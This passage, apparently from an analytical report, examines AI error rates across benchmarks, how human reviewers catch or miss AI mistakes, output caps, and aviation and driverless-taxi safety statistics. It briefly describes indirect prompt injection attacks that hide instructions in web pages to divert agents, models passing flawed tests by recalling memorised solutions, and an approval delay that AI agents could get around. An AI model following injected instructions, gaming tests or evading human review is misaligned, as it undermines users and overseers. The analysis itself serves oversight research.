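This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and given partial answers or none to the other 10%.

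Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was below the third-place score of 46, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | About 22% | About 10% | About 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Under 50% | At most about 4% | About half or more | 4% |

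Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Argon but gives at least five times as many wrong answers. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 10 units and a missing or partial answer a loss of 1, Fable's loss would be about 230 units per 100 questions. Argon's would be at most about 136, even if it got none right.

The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, because it almost never attempted an answer.

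Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025 and revised it in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy to show differences between models. Most models' scores fell as a result, although the models had not changed. OpenAI likewise dropped some older security tests once recent models scored nearly perfectly on them. Test designers need questions that models still get wrong, so they keep replacing easy questions with harder ones. Published error rates can therefore stay high for years even while models make fewer errors on any given question.

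### The same test, one model later

It is fairer to compare an older and a newer model on the same test. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's tests fell from 12.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety testing, includes results for indirect prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in a web page or document to divert an agent from its user's request. The share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

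100Q-Hard is Anthropic's set of difficult factual questions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly and Claude Mythos Preview 60.1%. Another 12.9% of Mythos Preview's responses were uncertain, which leaves 27% wrong.

OpenAI also tested three versions of GPT-5 on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. The share of responses with at least one major error rose from 7.3% with GPT-5 to 8.8% with GPT-5.1, then fell to 5.8% with GPT-5.2.

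| What the test counts | Older model | Newer model | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a major error, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 1.3 |
| Questions not answered correctly, Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 59% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Hallucinations, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 12.2% | 4.2% | 2.9 |
| Successful prompt injections, before and after GPT-6 Astra | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18 |

OpenAI trained Astra, which showed the largest improvement, against GPT-Red, the same automated attacker used in the test. Astra's advantage might be smaller against attackers that use different methods.

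OpenAI also warns that some of its safety tests consist of cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Choosing cases this way can exaggerate progress too. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of cases, independently of each other. If a test contains only the older model's failures, the older model fails on all of them and the newer one on about 10%, although they are equally good overall.

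### Clinical notes and invented findings

In a study by Asgari and colleagues that Naito cites, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences that language models had written for medical notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, and found that the notes omitted 3.45% of the relevant statements. Because a note contains many sentences, the share of notes with an error is higher than the share of sentences with one. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination.

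Omar and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle false input by writing 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. The models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and settings. A prompt that warned them about inaccurate information cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, so at least a third of these errors were avoidable without a better model.

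The closest recent results come from outside medicine. Anthropic tested how its models respond when a prompt refers to material that isn't there. Claude Opus 4.7 failed in 8.2% of cases and the more capable Mythos Preview in 6.2%. But Mythos Preview did worse when the prompt asked for a tool the model didn't have, failing in 15.2% of cases compared with 10.5% for Opus 4.7. These rates are far below 82%, but a missing document is probably easier to notice than a made-up laboratory test with a plausible name.

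Neither medical study tested successive generations of models on the same cases, so a hospital can't use either study to estimate how fast errors are falling. A threefold improvement on general questions may not carry over to the hospital's own records.

### Does each "nine" take the same work?

Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines. Working 90% of the time is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014, but more than a decade later he thought self-driving was still far from finished.

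He meant this as a warning that an impressive demonstration may have reached only the first nine. But each nine is a tenfold reduction in errors, so his rule also implies that steady work makes the error rate fall exponentially, with no floor. He estimated that his team had achieved two or three nines in about five years. At that pace, the error rate would fall by a factor of 2.5 to 4 each year, near the slow end of the estimates based on METR's time horizons.

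Patel objected that self-driving might be a poor guide to language models. Self-driving engineers spent years on basic perception and common sense, which general models now provide, and each additional copy of a language model costs far less than a car. Karpathy largely agreed about the cost. He was less sure about the first point, because language models still have many gaps, and he thought software engineering covers a wider range of problems than driving.

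His rule may also be too optimistic. In the scaling laws for language models, the reducible part of the prediction loss follows a power law, so each halving of it takes the same *multiple* of resources. If error rates fell with the square root of the resources used, each nine would require 100 times the resources of the one before. The error rate would still have no floor, but progress would slow sharply unless budgets kept multiplying or researchers found better methods.

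An error rate that will level off is hard to distinguish early on from one that will keep falling by the same proportion. Suppose the error rates on two tasks both start at 20%. The first halves every year. The second has a fixed floor of 2%, and only the part above the floor halves every year. After one year, the rates are 10% and 11%.

| Year | No floor | Floor of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
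| 1 | 10% | 11% |
| 2 | 5% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 2.6% |

A small test might not show the difference after two years, but after five years one task has about four times the error rate of the other.

Most of the comparisons above involve only two models, which is too few to show the shape of the curve. Error rates fell by factors ranging from 1.3 to 18, so they don't fall at the same rate across tasks. The three GPT-5 models don't follow a smooth curve either. But none of these results shows a plateau. The closest case is GAIA, where the reliability score stayed flat while accuracy was still rising.

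### Mistakes in the answer key

Even an apparent plateau might come from mistakes in the test. If 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answers in the key, a perfect model will seem to have a 5% error rate. These mistakes also make earlier progress look smaller. Suppose a model's true error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and it is always marked wrong on questions with a faulty key. Its measured error rate falls from 14.5% to just under 6%, so a tenfold reduction looks like a reduction by a factor of about 2.4.

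Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was significantly higher on the clean tasks than on the full set. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because the task errors had made some agents look overconfident when they were correct. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so the task errors don't explain the weak results on those measures.

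SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, also has grading errors. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected all of a perfect programmer's solutions, the programmer would appear to fail 16.4% of the benchmark. A model can score better than that if it remembers the expected solutions, because these pass tests that reject other correct ones. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

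## Do human reviewers catch fewer errors as AI gets better and faster?

When people review a system's output, a lower error rate reduces losses only if the reviewers still catch enough of the remaining errors. There is some evidence that people spend less time checking a tool they believe is accurate. The evidence that they also let more errors through is weaker, and Naito cites no study that measures the gradual decline in judgment he describes.

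### When a better model lets more errors through

Let p be the model's own error probability and d the share of its errors that reviewers catch. Then:

pass-through rate = p × (1 − d)

| | Model's error rate | Share caught | Pass-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 80% | 1% |
| New model, equally careful reviewer | 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| New model, more trusting reviewer | 2% | 40% | 1.2% |

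In the last row the model makes 60% fewer errors, but the reviewer misses 60% of the remaining errors instead of 20%, so slightly more get through than before. The same number would get through if the reviewer caught half.

Worse reviewing can offset only a limited improvement in the model. A reviewer who used to miss 20% of errors can at most miss all of them, which is five times as many. If the model's error rate falls more than fivefold, the pass-through rate therefore falls even if the reviewer stops looking. For a reviewer who used to catch 99% of errors, the model's error rate would have to fall a hundredfold to give the same guarantee, so the danger is greatest where human checking has been very good.

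The formula also leaves out the harm that reviewers do. If they wrongly change a share f of the correct outputs, the final error rate is:

final error rate = p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f

With the new model and the trusting reviewer, an f of 1% would raise the final error rate from 1.2% to about 2.2%, which is higher than the model's 2% error rate without review.

### Overload and a shifting sense of normal

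Naito expects d to fall for two reasons, the simpler of which is overload. Suppose a model makes errors in 5% of documents, and a reviewer can check 100 documents a day and catches 80% of the errors in them. Any documents beyond those 100 go unchecked.

| Documents a day | Share checked | Share of all errors caught | Pass-through rate | Uncaught errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 80% | 1% | 1 |
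| 200 | 50% | 40% | 3% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 8% | 4.6% | 46 |

Output grows tenfold and uncaught errors grow 46-fold.

Psychologists have known for decades that attention is limited, so this part of the argument is well supported. But Naito's ceiling applies to one person. An organisation can hire more reviewers if it has the money and can find qualified people, or it can let the work wait. Naito cites the Japan Patent Office, where filings reached about 82,000 in December 2025, roughly 2.7 times the previous month's total, and he attributes the jump to AI drafting tools. The jump doesn't show that examiners missed more bad applications, because they may only have had a longer queue.

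Naito's other mechanism is a shift in a reviewer's sense of what sound work looks like. He bases it on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and mainly notices mismatches. AI prose is very regular, so it produces fewer mismatches as a reviewer reads more of it, and a small factual distortion in the usual style may no longer stand out. He adds that reviewers might become better at choosing among the options AI presents while overlooking dangers that appear in none of them.

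This is a conjecture. Naito cites a March 2026 paper by Park, Kim and Han as independent support, but the paper is a mathematical model. In the model, human ability collapses once AI passes a certain level of capability, and compulsory practice preserves much of it. Exposure to AI output could also make reviewers better at catching errors, since someone who has read thousands of AI-written memos may have learned where they tend to go wrong.

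Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough independent checking, has been studied far more. Naito cites a 2025 review of 35 studies in the journal *AI & Society*. By his account, the review found that the bias was not reduced by explaining the AI's reasoning or by feedback meant to correct people's level of trust. He also cites Kücking and colleagues (2024), who found that non-experts were more prone to the bias when using AI for clinical decisions. These findings suggest that the bias is real and hard to reduce. Testing whether it gets worse as AI improves would require an experiment that varies the quality of the AI.

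### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua reported such an experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications to identify candidates with strong mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested people's skills, so every decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and were told roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, and the results come from the other 32.

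| Help received | Accuracy of the tool alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker tool | 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Better tool | 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect tool | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

(For the assisted groups, the last two columns add the estimated effect of each tool to the average for the unassisted recruiters.)

Recruiters with the better tool spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, they took about as long as recruiters with no tool, so the weaker tool seems to have slowed people down, rather than the better one making them less attentive.

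The gap in accuracy was only one percentage point. If the two tools had the same effect, a gap at least that large would turn up about half the time. Dell'Acqua also scored the decisions on a ten-point scale that took the recruiters' confidence into account. Recruiters with the weaker tool scored higher on that scale, and the difference was borderline statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result on time. He also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentages. Recruiters were told that the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some", so they may have been reacting to the wording.

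Collins also points out a much larger effect, that recruiters overturned correct recommendations. Recruiters with the better tool could have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation, but they scored about 74%. They must therefore have overturned at least one in eight of the tool's correct recommendations, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes. Recruiters with the perfect tool were still wrong about 15% of the time.

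Review improves on the model's output only when reviewers correct more errors than they introduce:

p × d > (1 − p) × f

If reviewers catch half the errors of a model that is wrong 15% of the time, they can spoil up to 8.8% of its correct outputs before they do more harm than good. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, that limit falls to 0.5%. Reviewers who keep catching errors and spoiling correct outputs at the same rates can therefore start to do net harm as the model improves, and checking less may be the right response.

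I wouldn't apply this directly to a hospital. The recruiters had little information about each candidate, whereas a doctor can talk to the patient. Also, when a doctor objects mistakenly, the only result may be a second opinion, which takes time but does not make the treatment wrong.

Dell'Acqua's theory also differs from Naito's in its long-run prediction, which is that accuracy falls at first as the AI improves and then recovers. In his mathematical model, a worker can either make the effort to find the right answer or go along with the AI. The worker always makes the effort if the AI is useless, and doesn't need to if it is perfect. Mistakes happen in between, when the AI is good enough to trust but still sometimes wrong.

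### Doctors after the AI is switched off

An hour of reading applications can't show how years of working with AI affect a person's skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that overseeing AI takes skill that people maintain through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them this practice. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths that could become cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination, and researchers can later measure how well doctors do without it.

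Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after.

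The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence of lost skill. The researchers did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so differences in patients or time of year could explain some of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

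A newer trial did not find the same thing. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

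| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but they probably kept little, if any, of that gain afterwards. Three of the seven, all with below-average detection rates at the start, did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The apparent lasting gain almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination.

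The experienced doctors' results barely changed, but the data are also consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill. The Polish and Norwegian studies also counted different things, adenomas in one and larger polyps of any type in the other, and together they leave the question open.

Neither study measured d, because neither tested whether doctors notice the AI's mistakes. A doctor who finds fewer polyps alone will probably also find fewer of the ones the AI overlooks, but that is an inference. Colonoscopy is also a poor test of Naito's second mechanism, because the presence of a polyp is a matter of fact rather than judgment, unlike the soundness of a legal memo.

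### Do people and AI do better together?

To find out, a study has to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, and Dell'Acqua's results allow this comparison. Recruiters with the better tool did slightly better than recruiters alone and much worse than the tool alone. Recruiters with the weaker tool did better than either alone, but they beat the tool by only 0.4 percentage points, which is far too little to count as a success.

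Most studies don't test the AI working alone. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, randomised trials have consistently found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it, especially very small ones. Doctors using AI also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which may mean extra procedures that prevent no cancer. None of these trials could include an AI-only group, because the AI can't carry out the examination.

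In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank. The teams with AI made 50% more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, but the all-human teams produced better images. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment run with Boston Consulting Group, in which AI improved the performance of 758 knowledge workers on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as difficult. A reviewer therefore can't rely on how hard a task looks when deciding how closely to check the AI's work.

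So AI often improves on what people do unaided, but there is much less evidence that people improve on what the AI does. They should have the best chance when they know something relevant that the AI doesn't.

### Twice as much code

Naito's overload mechanism predicts that errors will multiply when output grows faster than reviewers can check it. Software development offers a partial test. He and colleagues (July 2026) report that the output of 802 developers doubled while their merge and revert rates stayed flat. The merge rate is the share of proposed changes to a program that get accepted, and the revert rate is the share that developers later undo.

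The flat revert rate is evidence against an obvious collapse in quality. If reviewers had started approving code that plainly didn't work, colleagues would have had to revert a larger share of it. But a flat rate on doubled output means twice as many reverts. If developers revert 2% of their changes, they revert 20 out of 1,000 and 40 out of 2,000.

A revert also requires someone to notice the problem. If 4% of accepted changes contain a serious error and developers find and revert half of those, the revert rate is 2%. If the error rate rose to 8% and developers found and reverted only a quarter of those changes, the revert rate would still be 2%. Developers fix some errors with a further change instead of a revert, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. Naito expects errors to accumulate unnoticed, so flat revert rates don't disprove his prediction.

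Organisations could measure d more directly by planting known errors in the work that reviewers see. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors one year and 50 of 100 similar ones the next, their checking has got worse, regardless of the revert rate. The planted errors would have to resemble the model's real ones, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows what the missed errors look like.

### Getting more out of each hour of review

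Overload lets the most errors through when reviewers pick documents at random. In the earlier example, a reviewer who could check only 100 of 1,000 documents saw 5 of the 50 errors and caught 4. Suppose the system can rank its outputs by uncertainty, and 30 of the 50 errors are in the 100 most uncertain documents. If the same reviewer checks those 100, they catch 24 errors, and the pass-through rate falls from 4.6% to 2.6%. The reviewer also has more reason to stay alert, because 30% of the documents they check contain an error.

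This depends on whether the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong, and most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on airline customer service did no better than chance at that. Organisations can also rank cases by how serious an error would be, which doesn't rely on the model's confidence estimates. Naito cites Bignami and colleagues (2025), who argue that hospitals should match the level of oversight to the risk because reviewing every output is infeasible.

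Checking selectively also makes economic sense. If an error costs $1,000 and a model errs in 5% of cases, a perfect check saves an average of $50. At an error rate of 0.5%, it saves $5, so a check that costs $10 is no longer worth making on every case. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns that firms in this position may accept occasional failures, delay adopting better AI or even prefer less reliable systems that keep people engaged. It also suggests that people add the most value by deciding when to trust the AI, and the least by trying to check everything.

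AI tools can also help people find errors. The colonoscopy system, for example, helped the inexperienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps. As Naito objects, somebody has to verify the tools, but nobody has to check every result. A company can test a tool on a sample of cases with known answers and then use it on many more, though it should repeat the test when the work changes. Such tools are less useful if they tend to make the same mistakes as the model, as the earlier figures on correlated errors showed.

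Checking can also be much easier than producing. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists, even if finding the right case took hours, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof automatically. But how much easier checking is depends on the type of error. A doctor can catch a false statement in a summary of a patient's record by looking up that one statement, but has to read the record to catch an omission, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

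### Capping output at what people can check

Naito's remedy is to limit the AI's output, V, to the amount that people can check, C_max:

permitted output = the smaller of V and C_max

This bounds expected loss, as long as the loss from a single error has an upper limit. With a cap of 100 documents a day, the reviewer in the overload example lets through one error a day. If the reviewer's judgment faded until they caught nothing, at most five errors a day would get through. A bounded loss can still be too large. One uncaught error a day may be tolerable in routine correspondence but not in prescribing drugs.

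Naito originally proposed four practical measures:

- a daily limit on the number of AI-assisted cases that one person may approve
- a ban on approving several AI outputs at once
- a compulsory delay before the approval button becomes active
- limits on the share of a business process that AI may handle and on its output per hour

In a later version he dropped the delay, reasoning that AI agents could get around it. He added rotation between types of task, and a rule that ties each approval to a verified person and sets a minimum time between that person's approvals.

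Capping AI output at what people can check means that some useful work doesn't get done. Suppose a correct output is worth $100 and an uncaught error costs $2,000. If the model errs 5% of the time, each unchecked output loses $5 on average, so the company should cap output. If the model errs 2% of the time, each unchecked output gains $58 on average, and a cap that blocks 900 of them a day costs over $50,000. The break-even error rate is about 4.8%. Naito is concerned with much larger losses. If an error costs $1 million, the break-even rate is about one in 10,000. A cap makes far more sense there, but even then its cost grows as the model improves. If the blocked outputs would have been diagnoses, some patients wait longer or see nobody.

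Naito replies that a cap also protects good work, because overwhelmed reviewers can't tell excellent outputs from mediocre ones. This is a fair argument for a cap when every output needs human judgment.

Of his three constraints, he claims output is the "sole" variable anyone can change, but the model's error rate and the share of errors caught also affect the loss. He dismisses improvements to the model because they do not "necessarily" reduce the pass-through rate. That is correct, but they may often do so. He dismisses stronger supervision because extra approvals and longer checklists add to the reviewers' burden, but this objection hardly applies to better targeting or better tools, which reduce that burden.

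Some of his own measures also work mainly by changing d. A ban on batch approval makes reviewers look at each item. Rotation is supposed to reset a reviewer's sense of what is normal, and if it does, employers can manage the decline he fears.

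## When does total loss grow while the error rate falls?

If severity stays fixed, total loss grows whenever use rises by a larger factor than the error probability falls. Suppose that over a year, use is multiplied by G and p is divided by F. Then:

this year's expected loss = last year's expected loss × G / F

If use triples while p halves, the loss rises by half. If use doubles while p falls to a third, the loss drops by a third. Percentages can mislead here. An 80% fall in p divides it by five, so it offsets a fivefold increase in use, not an 80% increase.

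### An error rate that never reaches zero

Naito's claim that expected loss must diverge holds if p has a fixed floor, but it may fail if p keeps shrinking while N grows. A simple formula shows how fast p has to shrink:

p = c / Nᵃ

Here c is a constant, and a sets how fast p falls as use grows. With a = 1, p halves each time N doubles. The formula describes how p and N move together, without assuming that use causes the improvement. Multiplying p by N gives the expected number of errors, c × N¹⁻ᵃ. This grows with N if a is below 1, stays constant if a is 1 and shrinks if a is above 1.

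Each case in the table starts with 10,000 decisions and an error rate of 1%. In the last row, p has a floor of 0.1%, and only the part above the floor shrinks, with a = 1.5.

| | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors in 1 million | Errors in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| a = 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| a = 1.5 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Floor of 0.1% | 100 | About 1,000 | About 100,000 |

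The company in the report's opening example matches the first row because its error rate fell tenfold while its decisions rose a hundredfold. In the third row, p is still above zero after 100 million decisions, but the expected number of errors has fallen to one and keeps falling toward zero.

So Naito's conclusion holds only if the error rate has a fixed floor or an a below 1. It isn't enough that the rate never reaches zero. We can tell which row of the table a particular use resembles only by measuring its rates.

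The formula gives the loss in one period. The running total since the system's introduction can keep growing even when the loss per period does not. If errors start at 100 a year and halve annually, their running total never exceeds 200, but if they stay at 100 a year, it grows without limit.

Many uses of AI also have a limit on volume. A hospital has only so many patients, and Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, according to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Even with an error floor, total loss would level off once AI handled every case. But that limit may be far away. Waymo drove about 51 million miles without a human driver between April and June 2026, an annual rate of roughly one sixteen-thousandth of the national total.

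### Better systems get more work

How much people use a system depends partly on how reliable it is. A hospital might refuse to let a system with a 5% error rate handle its prescriptions but accept one with a 0.1% rate. Economists call this kind of response a rebound. In the classic example, William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's coal consumption, because cheaper power made it worthwhile to run many more engines.

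A small model can show when a rebound in use cancels an improvement in the error rate. Suppose each use of a system costs a $10 fee plus the expected cost of errors, at $1,000 per error, and demand is so responsive that halving this full cost quadruples use.

| Error rate | Full cost per use | Change in use | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 2% | $50 to $30 | × 2.8 | × 1.4 |
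| 0.4% to 0.2% | $14 to $12 | × 1.4 | × 0.7 |

In the first row, errors are the main reason not to use the system, so halving the error rate brings in so much new work that the number of errors rises. In the second, the fee is most of the cost, so halving the error rate hardly affects demand. Under these assumptions, the number of errors peaks when p is 1% and falls as p decreases further. If demand were less responsive, so that halving the full cost only doubled use, better reliability would always reduce the number of errors.

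The fee can also fall, which is the case Naito has in mind when he says that cheaper models open up new work. If p stays at 0.2% and the fee drops from $10 to $5, use almost triples, and so do the errors. The model also assumes that users bear the losses from their own errors. A company whose errors hurt other people has less reason to limit its use while p is high.

Users also give better systems harder cases. Suppose a hospital uses a system with a 1% error rate for 1,000 routine cases and expects ten errors. A new system halves the error rate on every type of case, to 0.5% on routine ones and 5% on difficult ones. If the hospital gives it the same routine work plus 500 difficult cases, it should expect 30 errors, five from the routine cases and 25 from the difficult ones. The average error rate has doubled to 2%.

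### New work and work that people used to do

The loss from AI errors can grow while the total loss from human and AI errors falls. Suppose people make 100,000 decisions a year and get 1% of them wrong, an AI system would get 0.2% wrong, and every error causes the same loss. Handing all the decisions to the AI system would raise the number of AI errors from zero to 200 a year, but total errors would fall from 1,000 to 200.

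| | Human errors | AI errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People make all 100,000 decisions | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| AI takes them over | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| AI takes them over and makes 300,000 new ones | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| AI takes them over and makes 500,000 new ones | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Anyone who counted only the AI's errors would see a rise in all three cases with AI, but total errors rise only in the last. The break-even point is:

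new decisions = replaced decisions × (human error rate / AI error rate − 1)

In this case, that is four new decisions for every one the AI takes over from people. If the AI made more errors than people did, replacing their decisions would raise the loss even with no new decisions.

Waymo makes a similar calculation for its taxis but gets the threshold wrong. It argues that because its cars have over 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, they could cause a net increase in crashes only if they raised the total distance everyone drives by over 80%. The threshold actually depends on how many human-driven miles Waymo replaces. At an 82% lower crash rate, Waymo would cancel its benefit if it drove about 4.6 extra miles for each human mile it replaced. If it had replaced 1% of a city's driving, those extra miles would raise the city's traffic by less than 5%.

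Some evidence suggests that Waymo has added driving. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do, which adds tens of thousands of miles a day. Waymo was driving about 560,000 miles a day that spring, so these extra miles are far below the break-even point. They also come from cars travelling between passengers, not from people taking more rides because the cars became safer. Some passengers may otherwise have taken a bus, though. Streetsblog USA cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport riders, so the average driver is the wrong baseline for those trips.

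New work usually adds value as well as expected loss. If each decision in the opening example is worth $600 before counting errors, the company's net benefit rose from $1 million to $550 million, even though its expected loss rose tenfold. A growing loss is therefore not enough reason to cut back, though the people who suffer the errors may not be the ones who benefit.

### Naito's reply about human error

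Naito objects to comparing AI with people because test results may not carry over to real cases, and because an AI's true error rate is hard to measure where nobody can formally verify its answers. But nobody can formally verify a judge's or doctor's answers in those cases either, so the human error rate is just as uncertain.

His other objection is that introducing AI changes how well people perform. But the natural baseline is their error rate before the AI arrived, which stays fixed. Lost skill matters for the cases that people still handle. Suppose people used to get 1% of all cases wrong, and an AI with a 0.2% error rate takes over 80% of the cases. Total errors would rise only if people got more than 4.2% of the remaining cases wrong. They might, especially if those cases are the hardest, so a hospital should track errors in both the AI's cases and the remaining ones after it introduces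 the system.

Flying and driving allow fairer comparisons because outsiders can count crashes. Naito could also use this to say that his theory doesn't cover them, since it exempts fields where statistics can provide an external standard. But we can still use them to test the general claim that loss must grow with use whenever the chance of failure stays above zero.

### Commercial aviation

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) of MIT calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight will die on it, from an accident or a deliberate attack. MIT News reports their worldwide results in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

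| Period | Deaths per boarding | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | – |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | × 2.1 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | × 1.7 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | × 2.1 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | × 2.9 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | × 1.7 |

The risk fell by a factor of 39 and keeps dropping by about 7% a year, with no sign of the "irreducible risk level" that Barnett said people might expect. At that pace, deaths fall as long as boardings grow by less than about 7.5% a year.

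Boardings have grown more slowly than that. Cirium, an aviation data company, estimates that airlines carried about 1.5 billion passengers in 1990 and 5 billion in 2024, or about 3.6% growth a year. Over roughly the same period, the number of passenger deaths fell by about 80%. In the earlier formula, a was about 2.3, well above the level at which total loss starts to shrink.

The worldwide average is also not close to a technical limit. From 2018 to 2022, a passenger's risk of death per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the countries with the weakest safety records as in those with the strongest.

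Recent years look worse. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2025), a UN agency, counted 72 deaths on scheduled commercial flights in 2023 and 296 in 2024. The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes* gives the agency's figure for 2025 as 387. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four that year, but one of the four killed 260 people. With so few accidents, a single crash can double the annual death toll, so three years of data are too few to show whether the trend has changed.

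Longer averages suggest continued but slower progress. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, an improvement of about 5% a year. IATA's rate for all accidents, most of which kill nobody, has hardly moved, averaging 1.27 per million flights over the last five years and 1.31 over the last ten. This may be partly because IATA has not adjusted its $1 million damage threshold for inflation since 2005, so it now counts some milder accidents.

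Barnett credits better technology, extensive training and the work of safety agencies for the improvement. Naito accepts that aviation learned from its accidents, but says this worked because the accidents were visible and the industry grew slowly enough for institutions to keep up. The growth rates support his point about slow growth. A 7% annual improvement more than offsets 3.6% growth in use, but it would barely slow the rise in total loss if use doubled every year.

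### Driverless taxis

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the total for September 2025 as 127 million. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same types of road in the same cities, and weights the comparison towards the districts where its cars drive most.

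| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These figures include crashes that other drivers caused. They imply that Waymo cars were in about 180 injury crashes and that average drivers would have been in about 1,020 over the same distance.

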